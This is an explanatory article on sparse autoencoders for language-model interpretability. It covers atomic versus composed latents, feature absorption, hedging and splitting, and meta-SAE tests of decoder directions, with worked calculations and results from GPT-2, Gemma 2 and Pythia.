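# Atomic latents in sparse autoencoders: how to test for them, train for them, and weigh the cost in reconstruction

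## What a sparse autoencoder latent is, and what it would mean for one to be atomic

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns to describe the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few parts. The parts come from a long learned list called the dictionary, and each entry is a latent. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs, hope that each latent will stand for one concept, so that a person can tell from the active latents what the model is representing at a given word.

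Many latents stand for something recognisable, but they may not be the simplest parts available. A latent for red triangles, for example, may just combine "red" and "triangle". A latent that does not break down in this way is atomic. This matters to anyone who uses latents to look for signs of misalignment in a model or to steer it, because amplifying a latent that carries two concepts pushes the model towards both. But training methods that encourage atomicity usually make the SAE's reconstruction of the model's activations less accurate.

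### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, each token has an activation vector, which is a list of 1,280 numbers in GPT-2 large, an OpenAI model from 2019, and 3,584 in Google's Gemma 2 9B. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it. The vector at any depth is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

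The individual numbers in an activation vector, or neurons, are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Interpretability researchers therefore look for other units. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. The simplest such structure is a direction. According to the linear representation hypothesis, an activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of directions, one for each concept present. The hypothesis has known counterexamples, and Barez and colleagues treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings.

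A space of 1,280 dimensions can hold at most 1,280 mutually perpendicular directions, far fewer than the number of concepts a model needs for ordinary text. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. The number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, one active feature looks like faint activity in others. This interference stays low as long as few features are active at once.

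*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in a tiny network that had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) showed more generally that if at most k of m features are active together, a number of neurons proportional to k² log m is enough to store all of them and read each one back with a linear probe. For a fixed k, the number of storable features therefore grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

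These results show that superposition is possible and efficient, but not that large language models use it. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for such models. They point out that neurons can respond to several concepts even when features do not outnumber neurons, and that methods like SAEs can find interpretable directions even without superposition. An interpretable latent therefore does not prove that the model itself uses that unit, so it helps to reserve "latent" for the SAE's entry and "feature" for the model's own property.

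### How the autoencoder encodes and decodes

An SAE takes an activation vector x and rewrites it in two steps. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, these are

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The first equation is the encoder. Each row of the matrix W_enc belongs to one latent and measures how well x matches that latent's pattern. Adding b_enc shifts the results, and the function σ sets nearly all of them to zero. The output, f(x), is a long list of activation strengths, one per latent. The second equation is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is one latent's decoder direction. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by its latent's strength, plus a constant vector b_dec.

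A latent therefore has an encoder half, which determines when it fires, and a decoder half, which determines what it adds to the reconstruction. Zhang and Wang (2026) explain in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* why the two can point in different directions. Activation vectors cluster around a common average, so an encoder row close to that average would fire on nearly every token. Sparsity forces encoder rows away from the average, but decoder directions can still align with the concept.

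The dictionary has many more latents than there are dimensions in the vector it describes. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) used 20,480 latents for the 1,280 dimensions of GPT-2 large, with an average of 64 active per token. This average number of non-zero entries in f(x) across inputs is called the L0.

Training minimises a loss with two main terms and a helper:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x)) + α L_aux

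The squared distance penalises reconstruction error, S penalises the use of many latents, with λ setting how heavily, and L_aux revives latents that have stopped firing. The natural choice for S would be L0, but L0 is a count, so it gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Early SAEs therefore penalised the sum of the activation strengths (the L1 norm), which shrinks the strengths even when a concept is clearly present. The SAE can also reduce this penalty without using fewer latents, by lowering its strengths and lengthening its decoder directions to compensate, so designers usually fix the decoder directions at length one.

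BatchTopK avoids the penalty. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) process a batch of n tokens, keep the n × k largest activations across the whole batch and set the rest to zero. The average number of active latents per token during training is then exactly k, but individual tokens can differ widely. In one of their SAEs, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so a token's latents do not depend on what else is in the batch. Fixing k also makes SAEs easier to compare. Two SAEs trained with the same k use the same number of latents on average, so neither can achieve a better reconstruction by using more of them.

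### Measures of reconstruction

Work on SAEs often uses two kinds of measure. One compares the vectors x and x̂. The other replaces x with x̂ inside the language model, runs the rest of the model, and compares its predictions with the original ones. Several measures of the second kind use cross-entropy (CE), the average penalty for giving low probability to the token that actually comes next.

| Measure | Calculation | Perfect reconstruction |
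|---|---|---|
| Squared error | average of ‖x − x̂‖² | 0 |
| Explained variance | 1 − (average ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average ‖x − μ‖²), with μ the mean activation | 1 |
| CE increase | CE with x̂ − CE with x | 0 |
| Loss recovered | (CE with x̂ − CE with zeros) / (CE with x − CE with zeros) | 1 |
| KL divergence | distance from the original next-token distribution to the one produced with x̂ | 0 |

Squared error depends on the scale of the activations, so it can only be used to compare SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model. Explained variance, as *Aligned Training* (2026) defines it, removes this dependence on scale. A score of 0 means the SAE does no better than always outputting the mean activation.

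Loss recovered depends on how badly the model performs in the comparison case. Leask and colleagues reported it for eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, using two baselines. The smallest SAE, with 768 latents, scored 0.915 when the baseline replaced activations with zeros and 0.876 when it replaced them with their mean. Across the eight SAEs, squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while the score against zeros rose only from 0.915 to 0.980. Zeroing a layer damages the model so badly that any reasonable reconstruction scores close to 1.

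KL divergence compares the model's full lists of next-token probabilities with and without the reconstruction, while cross-entropy uses only the probability of the token that came next. A reconstruction can change the model's predictions in ways that cancel out in the average cross-entropy but still raise the KL divergence. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes a version of KL divergence rescaled like loss recovered, with zeroed activations as the baseline.

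None of these numbers measures whether the latents are good concepts. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an SAE with infinitely many latents could in theory give every activation vector its own latent. It would then reconstruct every vector perfectly with an L0 of 1 while explaining nothing about the model.

### Monosemantic, atomic, blended and composed

Most early hopes for SAEs concerned monosemanticity, the property of firing on inputs that share one coherent meaning. Atomicity also requires that this meaning not split into simpler ones. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a model represents three colours (red, green, blue) and three shapes (circle, square, triangle). One SAE might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and represent a red triangle with two of them. A larger SAE might have nine latents, one per combination, and represent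 the same object with one. The "red triangle" latent is monosemantic because it fires only on red triangles, but it is not atomic because it splits into red and triangle.

A latent can fail to be atomic in two ways. A composed latent represents a specific combination of concepts that could each have their own latent, and it fires when all of them are present. A blended latent covers unrelated concepts and fires when any of them is present. Zhang and Wang imagine one that fires on mentions of either Socrates or Los Angeles.

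The decoder direction can look the same whether a latent represents an "and" or an "or" of two features. The direction for "red triangle" is roughly the sum of the red and triangle directions. A latent shared by Socrates and Los Angeles minimizes squared error with a direction somewhere between theirs, which is also a weighted sum. Telling an "and" from an "or" therefore requires looking at the inputs on which the latent fires.

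The literature does not always distinguish the two. Levinson defines an atomic latent as a single coherent concept drawn from a single underlying subspace of the model's representation, and calls the common failure "subspace blending". The leading illustration, though, is a latent for Albert Einstein that Leask and colleagues decomposed into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". That latent is composed, because it fires on Einstein but not on every German or every scientist.

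Atomicity is also part of a larger goal, which is to find a canonical set of units. Leask and colleagues call a set canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that there is only one such set, it leaves out no necessary feature, and none of its units divides into smaller ones. These conditions are separate, so a dictionary could consist entirely of indivisible latents and still miss half of what the model represents, or be one of several equally good dictionaries.

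### Three properties that share the name

Researchers who report on atomicity measure at least three things:

- **Single meaning.** One explanation covers everything that makes the latent fire. A common measure is the fuzzing score, for which a judge model receives a written explanation of the latent and tries to tell real activations from altered ones.
- **Irreducible direction.** The latent's decoder direction is not a sum of a few simpler directions. The usual test is a meta-SAE, a small second SAE trained on the decoder directions of the first.
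- **Independent firing.** Whether the latent fires gives no information about whether others fire. The phi coefficient (φ) measures this for a pair of latents as the correlation between their on/off patterns, with 0 for independence.

Levinson uses all three side by side, which is sensible because they can disagree. In the coloured-shapes example, suppose that every input contains exactly one shape and that all nine combinations are equally common. Each of the nine combination latents has a single meaning but a direction that splits in two. No two of them fire together, so φ = −1/8 for every pair. Among the six simple latents, any colour is independent of any shape (φ = 0), but two colours exclude each other, as do two shapes, and φ = −1/2 for those pairs. The average size of φ over all pairs is 0.125 for the composed dictionary and 0.2 for the atomic one, so testing only for independent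 firing would wrongly favour the composed dictionary.

Real latents fire far more rarely than these. Latents in Levinson's GPT-2 dictionary fire on one token in 320 on average, and at that rate mutual exclusion yields a φ of only about −0.003. But the dictionary-wide averages that Levinson compares are about as small, so the effect is not negligible relative to them.

Two latents can just as well fire together because the things they represent occur together. Every pig is a mammal, so a latent for pigs and a latent for mammals will both fire whenever the text mentions a pig, if both work correctly. Their firing is correlated even though each has only one meaning.

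A latent may also have a simple direction and a complicated trigger. Zhang and Wang describe "feature sharding", in which several latents write nearly the same direction, such as the one for colour, but each fires only when colour coincides with some unrelated context, for instance gendered language. In an SAE on Pythia-160M, a small research model, they found one latent that fired on "the" and another that fired on possessives such as "whose". The cosine similarity (1 means identical, 0 perpendicular) was 0.74 between their decoder directions but only 0.21 between their encoder rows. The two fired 316 and 57 times in the sample, but only 7 times together. Checking decoder directions alone would not reveal the extra condition in each latent's trigger.

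The choice of measure depends on a choice about the level of detail. Zhang and Wang call a unit atomic if it is credited directly in an explanation, without being broken down further, and they leave the level of detail to whoever needs the explanation. For someone who wants to know whether a model has recognised a reference to Einstein, a single Einstein latent is more useful than four latents for science, fame, Germany and astronomy. But someone who wants to change what the model associates with Germany needs the separate latents. Levinson, whose method aims to make latents less decomposable, concedes that it may still be worth giving Einstein an entry in the dictionary.

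Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, suggest that the right level of detail may be objective, because under certain conditions one set of atoms would describe a model's activations more efficiently than any other. They give the example of a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word each time, but the new word doesn't fit when the person sees a tree with no sidewalk.

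## Why ordinary training produces latents that are not atomic

An SAE's loss function doesn't refer to concepts, and a dictionary of atomic latents often doesn't give the lowest loss. The sparsity term favours latents that combine concepts, and it can stop general latents from firing on some inputs where they should. When the dictionary is too small, the reconstruction term also mixes correlated features into one latent.

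### Composition

If the model gives each of the three colours and three shapes from the earlier example its own direction, all of length one and perpendicular to each other, then a blue square is x = blue + square. An SAE with six atomic latents reconstructs it by firing "blue" and "square" with strength 1 each. An SAE with nine composed latents has a single latent for blue squares, with direction (blue + square)/√2, where dividing by √2 keeps the length at one. This latent fires alone, with strength √2.

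| Code for a blue square | Latents needed for all nine objects | Active latents (L0) | Sum of strengths (L1) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Composed | 9 | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 0 |

Both codes reconstruct x perfectly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity term, which is lower for the composed code under either L0 or L1. BatchTopK also favors the composed code. It limits the total number of active latents in a batch, so using one latent instead of two for a token lets the SAE activate another elsewhere to reduce error.

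Composition takes more latents, however. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 atomic latents or 100 composed ones, so a larger dictionary has more room for combinations. Even a small dictionary may include some. *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (Till, 2024) describes a hypothetical SAE with three latents and three features to represent, two common and one rare. If the common features often occur together, the SAE may use one latent for each of them and the third for their combination. It then leaves out the rare feature, because the sparsity gained from the combined latent outweighs the occasional error from missing that feature.

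If the two intensities instead vary independently, so that x = p·blue + q·square, the composed latent can still only add equal amounts of blue and square. Its best strength is (p + q)/√2, which leaves a squared error of (p − q)²/2. For p = 1 and q = 0.5, the error is 0.125, a tenth of the squared length of x, while the atomic code still reconstructs x exactly. With a penalty of λ per active latent, the composed code has a lower total loss only when (p − q)²/2 is less than λ.

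One composed latent is therefore no longer enough, but the SAE can fire it with strength 0.71 and add "blue" with strength 0.5. This reconstructs x exactly with two active latents, as the atomic code does, but with an L1 of 1.21 instead of 1.5, so an L1 penalty still favors using the composed latent. Till pointed out that a wide SAE could instead learn several composed latents for different proportions of the same two features.

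*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on a tiny network that stored two pairs of features in two dimensions. Each input contained one feature from each pair. The SAEs mostly learned combinations of features, and they learned them more cleanly when the features' intensities were independent, which surprised the researchers. The network's geometry helps explain why. It stored the two members of each pair as opposite directions, so the four combinations lay on the diagonals between them. Any input is an exact weighted sum of two neighbouring diagonals. If intensities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the average L1 is lower with the diagonals (0.94) than with the original features (1).

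Commenters on the post objected that the diagonals were the natural axes of this data, so the SAEs had made no mistake. Anders accepted this for the data with equal intensities. In another version of the data, where 75% of inputs contained only one feature, more SAEs learned the individual features, but not reliably. Anders and colleagues also expected less composition in larger problems, because two sets of n features form n² pairs and each pair becomes rare. If they are right, the combinations most likely to get their own latents in a language model are those common in its text.

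SAEs trained on GPT-2 small show signs of the same process. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions and found that some latents in a larger SAE resembled several latents in a smaller one. When they replaced groups of latents in the smaller SAE with their counterparts from the larger one, the average L0 fell, as expected if each latent in the larger SAE carries more information.

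### Feature splitting

Feature splitting occurs when several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace one broad latent in a small SAE. Leask and colleagues cite an example from earlier work at Anthropic, in which a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as plain text) split into three. One fired on letters, one on digits and one on encoded ASCII text.

Splitting can be harmless. One SAE in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, has a latent for tokens that start with a capital L and another for those that start with a lower-case l. Each is easy to recognise, and together they cover "starts with L". Splitting does more damage when the general concept disappears. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation marks" latent that splits into commas, periods and question marks. If the language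 model uses the general category, no latent represents that category after the split.

Researchers disagree about what splitting reveals. Anthropic's SAE with 512 latents had one for "the" in mathematical prose, while its SAE with 16,384 latents had one for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. Anthropic suggested that the model has many such specific features, which a small SAE can only summarise. Till argued that the model may instead have separate features for "the", for mathematics and for each branch of mathematics, and that a wide SAE has room for more of their combinations. If Till is right, the direction for "the" in topology should be roughly a sum of the directions for these simpler features.

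### Absorption

Every occurrence of the word "elephant" starts with E. A model that represents both facts has a parent feature, "starts with E", and a child feature, "elephant", that is never active without its parent. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, showed how an SAE can save a latent in such cases:

1. In the atomic solution, two latents fire on "elephant", one for each feature.
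2. The decoder direction of the "elephant" latent takes on the "starts with E" direction, so this latent now adds both features to the reconstruction.
3. The encoder of the "starts with E" latent takes on a negative "elephant" component, which cancels its response whenever the word is "elephant".
4. The "elephant" latent now fires alone. The reconstruction is still perfect, but L0 has fallen from 2 to 1.

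The general latent now fires on words that start with E, except "elephant", although its decoder direction is still exactly "starts with E". The "elephant" latent fires on the right word, but its decoder direction combines two features, "elephant" and "starts with E". A test of decoder directions could therefore flag the "elephant" latent but miss that the general latent doesn't fire on "elephant".

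Chanin and colleagues proved that an L1 penalty rewards every step towards this solution. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The parent's encoder becomes parent − δ·child, and the child's decoder becomes child + δ·parent. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, while the expected L1 is

P(both)·(2 − δ) + P(parent alone),

which falls steadily as δ rises. The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than one. If its length stays at one, the L1 on an "elephant" token is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which also falls all the way, from 2 to √2.

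A follow-up post, *Toy models of feature absorption in SAEs*, reports the same behaviour in a small simulation with four features and four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) could occur only with another (the parent), the child's latent fired with strength 1.42 (about √2) when both occurred, and the parent's latent stayed at zero.

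Absorption also occurred under looser conditions. When the parent's intensity varied with a standard deviation of 0.1, its latent fired weakly alongside the child's, or not at all if the parent was faint. In another run, the parent was absent from 5% of the child's occurrences. The parent's latent still fired with strength 0.61 when the child was present, but it stopped doing so when the researchers quadrupled the L1 penalty.

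#### The first-letter experiment

Finding absorption in a language model requires knowing when a latent should fire. Chanin and colleagues chose spelling because the right answer is known for every word. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, prompts that listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a new word, and recorded the activation vector at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe (a simple classifier that predicts the answer from the activation vector) on 80% of the words and tested it on the rest. They then looked for the Gemma Scope latent that best matched each probe.

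No SAE's latents matched the probes' accuracy. In the sparsest SAEs, the latents rarely fired on words with the wrong first letter but missed many words with the right one. In one layer-3 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score was 0.81, where F1 combines the share of firings that are correct with the share of correct words found, and 1 is perfect. Yet it did not fire on "short", where latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, fired instead.

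The decoder direction of latent 1085 had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. The researchers then set latent 1085 to zero, which lowered the model's score for the right letter, relative to the other letters, far more than zeroing any other latent did. When they removed the S direction from latent 1085 before zeroing it, the effect vanished, so the model had been using the absorbed direction to spell the word.

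They turned this analysis into an absorption rate:

1. **Find the latents for a letter.** Train a probe on the best latent, then on the best two, and so on. If one more latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, count it as part of a split feature.
2. **Find the gaps.** Collect the words that the original probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fire, up to 200 per letter.
3. **Look for a replacement.** Estimate the effect of removing each active latent. Count an absorption if the most important one has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the next.
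4. **Calculate the rate.** Divide the number of absorptions by the number of words with that letter that the probe classified correctly.

The second step separates absorption from ordinary splitting. If "starts with L" has split into an upper-case latent and a lower-case latent, a word that activates either one does not count as a gap.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and smaller sets they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The absorption rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. The Llama set included TopK SAEs, which fix the number of active latents for each token, so the problem is not confined to SAEs trained with an L1 penalty.

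The rate is probably an underestimate, because the metric misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the general latent fires weakly instead of not at all. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later position in the prompt. It is uncertain how far the numbers carry over to other concepts. Spelling is an unusually strict hierarchy, since "short" always starts with S, and the simulations suggest that absorption is weaker where the link is looser.

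For most concepts there is no such answer key, so researchers often infer the hierarchy from the latents themselves. They treat one latent as another's parent if it fires nearly every time the other does. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) showed that this rule can mislead. One latent with no discernible meaning fired on 20% of tokens and so qualified as the parent of most others. A latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" qualified as the parent of one for "Republican" and "Democrat". The rule would also miss a fully absorbed pair, because the parent never fires when the child does.

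### When a parent replaces its children

A general latent can also take over from specific ones. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan et al., 2026) calculates when a single "fruit" latent gives a lower training loss than separate latents for apple, banana and pear. The paper calls this absorption too, although in the spelling experiment the specific latent took over from the general one.

In their model, each child's direction is the parent direction v plus a part of its own, αrᵢ. The vectors v and rᵢ have length one and are perpendicular, so α measures how distinctive each child is. When k children are active together, the activation vector is kv + α(r₁ + … + r_k). With a penalty of λ per active latent, the two options cost:

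- **Child latents:** λk, with no reconstruction error.
- **Parent latent:** λ + α²k, because the children's distinctive parts are lost.

Using the parent latent gives a loss no higher than using the child latents when λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1). For α² = 0.25, this threshold is 0.5 with two active children and 0.33 with four. With one active child, the parent latent always gives a higher loss, because either option uses one latent and only the parent leaves an error.

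This result assumes a penalty on L0 and compares only these two options, although a real dictionary can contain the parent along with some of the children's distinctive parts. It also requires at least two children in the same activation vector, but a single word usually names only one fruit. According to the paper's appendix, the theorem does not predict the gaps that Chanin and colleagues found.

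The evidence from trained SAEs is mixed. In simulated data, TopK SAEs switched from child to parent latents close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. Zhang and colleagues then studied Pythia-160M using 50 families of related words from WordNet, a lexical database. They had preregistered a prediction that words in families with higher thresholds would share the same strongest latent less often, with a correlation of −0.6 or lower. The correlation was instead +0.41. They traced much of this to family size, because words in a small family share a latent more often by chance.

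They then developed a different measure, based on how closely the decoder directions match the parent and child directions, and fixed it before testing it on new families. The correlations on the new families were −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11, both in the predicted direction. This is better evidence than a fit to the original families, but it comes from one small model and a measure chosen after the first had failed. The formula is useful for understanding the trade-off, but we can't yet use it to predict which latents a given SAE will lack.

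### Hedging and the width of the dictionary

Composition and absorption both come from the sparsity term. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that the reconstruction term causes a different failure when an SAE has too few latents. They trained an SAE with a single latent on data with two features, a parent present in 25% of inputs and a child present in a fifth of those. An atomic latent would represent only the parent, but the trained latent also included the child's direction, about a quarter as strongly as the parent's.

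A short calculation gives the same result. Let the latent's direction have length one and lie at an angle θ from the parent towards the child, and let the same direction serve as encoder and decoder. The squared error is sin²θ when the parent is alone and 1 − sin 2θ when both are present. These cases make up 20% and 5% of inputs, so the average error is

0.20 sin²θ + 0.05 (1 − sin 2θ).

The error is lowest where tan 2θ = 0.5, at an angle of about 13°. The child's share relative to the parent's is then tan θ = 0.24, close to the quarter that the researchers observed. A small tilt adds very little error when the parent is alone, because that error grows with the square of the angle, but it reduces the error in proportion to the angle when both features are present. Some mixing therefore lowers the overall error for any such pair, however rare the child is.

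This example keeps the same two features but gives the SAE a second latent. The figures below are averages over all inputs, and every decoder direction has length one.

| Latents available | Code | Squared error | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Parent only | 0.050 | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| One | Hedged | 0.038 | 0.25 | 0.255 |
| Two | Atomic | 0 | 0.30 | 0.300 |
| Two | Absorbed | 0 | 0.25 | 0.271 |

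With one latent, the hedged code has lower error than the atomic one. A heavier L0 penalty does not prevent hedging, because the child appears only when the latent is already firing. Adding a second latent removes the reason for hedging but makes absorption possible. The atomic and absorbed codes then both reconstruct the input perfectly, and the absorbed code is sparser.

Hedging can occur without a hierarchy. When the second feature was less likely to occur alongside the first, the single latent included a negative amount of the second feature. An SAE with two latents recovered both features correctly when they were only correlated, whether positively or negatively. More width therefore fully fixes hedging in simple cases without a hierarchy.

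To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it. For comparison, they also trained an unextended copy on the same text. If the old latents had contained parts of features that now have their own latents, the old latents' decoder directions should shift as they lose those parts. The "hedging degree" is the size of this shift along the new latents' directions, minus the shift expected along random directions. The measure uses decoder directions because absorption changes the parent latent's encoder but not its decoder.

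On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the hedging degree was much higher in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as the dictionary grew, but did not reach zero even with 65,536 latents. In one case, a single latent added to an SAE with 8,192 latents came to represent links to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of this direction represented "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links. The hedging degree shows that mixing took place, but not how much it would harm someone using the latent.

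An SAE on a language model can have all of these problems at once. It lacks latents for some features, which leads to hedging, and the features it does cover include many hierarchies and common combinations. Making it wider reduces hedging but allows more absorption and composition. When SAEs of different widths are compared on absorption alone, the narrower one will therefore tend to score better, even if its latents are more mixed. Matryoshka SAEs, which train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, reduce absorption but increase hedging in the small ones. A very low L0 also slightly increased hedging in BatchTopK SAEs.

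## Testing whether decoder directions break down into simpler ones

When an SAE composes features, its decoder directions share parts. For example, the directions for "red triangle", "red square" and "red circle" all contain the direction for red. If a dictionary has many such latents, it should be possible to rebuild each one's direction from a few directions in a much smaller set. Leask and colleagues check this with the meta-SAE test, which measures how well a small second SAE can reconstruct the first one's decoder directions. They call the second SAE's latents meta-latents.

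### How to run a meta-SAE

1. **Collect the directions.** Take the decoder direction of every latent and scale it to length one. Leave out latents that never fire, because their directions may have barely moved from their random starting values. Each direction is one data point, so this step needs no text.
2. **Choose the size and sparsity.** The meta-SAE must be much smaller than the dictionary, or it can simply copy the directions. Leask and colleagues used about 5% as many meta-latents as latents, with an average of four active per direction. Levinson later used about 9%, with eight active.
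3. **Train it.** The loss is the same as for an ordinary SAE. The data set is tiny by comparison, so training goes over it many times (2,000 times for Leask and colleagues).
4. **Calculate the variance explained.** This is the explained variance defined earlier, with decoder directions in place of activation vectors. A high value means that the directions share parts.
5. **Train a control.** Train a meta-SAE of the same size and sparsity on directions that share no parts, and compare the two scores.
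6. **Inspect the decompositions.** List the meta-latents active on each latent of interest, and interpret each meta-latent by looking at all the latents that activate it. If only one meta-latent is active, the meta-SAE has matched the latent to a similar direction and has not decomposed it.

The procedure gives every latent the same weight however often it fires, whereas an ordinary SAE is trained on common concepts far more often than rare ones. A reader of an early write-up of the method pointed out that a meta-SAE will therefore tend to have coarser units for common concepts and finer ones for rare concepts. Sampling each direction in proportion to its latent's average activation would reduce the difference.

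### What the test found in GPT-2 small

Leask and colleagues applied the test to an SAE with 49,152 latents, trained on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, where activation vectors have 768 dimensions. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and explained 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions. Four meta-latents are active for each latent, so each meta-latent contributes to 85 latents on average.

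Many of the decompositions make sense to a person:

| Latent | Meta-latents active on it |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | science; famous people; astronomy; Germany; electricity; an initial capital E |
| Rugby | sport; an initial R; Ireland; leagues; actions and activities |
| Android operating system | mobile phones; operating systems; Californian cities |

Some parts concern the word's spelling rather than its meaning. Others are only loosely connected to the concept, such as electricity for Einstein, whose main work was on relativity and quantum mechanics. The parts do seem to affect the language model, since swapping some of them between the Tokyo and Paris latents changed some of the model's associations with Tokyo but not others.

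The decompositions are also incomplete. The six meta-latents for Einstein fire with strengths of 0.31, 0.30, 0.25, 0.21, 0.20 and 0.19. If their directions have length one and are roughly perpendicular, they account for about 37% of the Einstein direction's squared length, which is the sum of the squares of these strengths. The other 63% could be specific to Einstein, or it could consist of further parts that the meta-SAE has no meta-latents for.

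To check the decompositions on a larger scale, Leask and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write explanations of the latents and meta-latents. They then gave it the explanations of the meta-latents active on one latent and asked which of five latents they described. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. But the four wrong options were random latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often be enough. For example, "mobile phones" and "operating systems" will usually distinguish a latent for Android from four unrelated ones. A harder test would draw the wrong options from latents that share a meta-latent with the right one.

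### Comparison with smaller SAEs

If the meta-latents are real building blocks, an SAE with only a few thousand latents should learn them too. Leask and colleagues compared them with the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size (3,072 latents), trained directly on GPT-2's activations. Many meta-latents had a close counterpart there. They then replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from an ordinary SAE and retrained only the encoder, which made the reconstruction only slightly worse. This suggests that the large SAE's latents are approximately sparse combinations of directions that smaller SAEs learn on their own.

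The match is looser for individual latents. In the smaller SAE, the astronomy latent closest to the Einstein latent fires mostly on the Moon, the Earth, planets and asteroids, while the corresponding meta-latent also covers galaxies, astronauts and Star Wars. The researchers also drew two maps of the large dictionary, one linking latents that share a meta-latent and the other linking latents that are close to the same latent of the 3,072-latent SAE. The maps had the same number of links, but only about 29% of the links appeared in both.

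SAE stitching provides more direct evidence. It moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. Leask and colleagues call a latent novel if the error falls, because the latent adds information that the smaller SAE lacked. They call it a reconstruction latent if the error rises, because the smaller SAE already had the information, which is now added twice.

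Trying every combination of latents would take too long, so *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann, Leask and colleagues, 2024) sorts the larger SAE's latents by their highest cosine similarity to any decoder direction in the smaller SAE. Those above 0.7 count as reconstruction latents. The paper calls this threshold somewhat arbitrary, but it is near the point where most latents switch from reducing the error to increasing it. For two Gemma Scope SAEs, that point was 0.4.

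When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger SAE's latents were novel, and adding them all to the smaller SAE reduced its squared error by almost 10%. One of them fires on "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller SAE has a cosine similarity of about 0.3. To check the threshold, they also compared SAEs of equal size and found that 94% of latents had a counterpart above 0.7. Most of the novel latents therefore come from the larger dictionary rather than from chance differences between training runs.

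The reconstruction latents include those mentioned earlier that resemble several smaller-SAE latents at once, as composed latents would. But the 0.7 threshold can detect only the simplest combinations. A latent made of two perpendicular directions in equal parts has a cosine of 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 with each, just above the threshold. With three equal parts, the cosine falls to 1/√3 ≈ 0.577, and the latent counts as novel. The Einstein latent's highest cosine with any latent in the 3,072-latent SAE is only 0.39, although its closest latents there include ones for science, prominent figures and Germany. A "novel" latent may therefore be a new combination of latents the smaller SAE already has. A meta-SAE can detect such combinations because it adds several directions together.

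### How much a meta-SAE explains by chance

To interpret a score of 55%, we need to know what the same meta-SAE would score on directions that have nothing in common. A lower limit is easy to estimate. In d dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions is roughly normally distributed around 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. The largest of m such values is about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the mean, so the best match among m random directions has a cosine of about

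√(2 ln m / d).

A direction captures a share of a vector's variance equal to the square of their cosine, which here is 2 ln m / d. For 2,304 directions in 768 dimensions, this is 2 × 7.74 / 768, or about 2%, so four such directions capture about 8%. The formula slightly overestimates the share for dictionaries of this size, so a meta-SAE with random directions should capture a little less than 8%.

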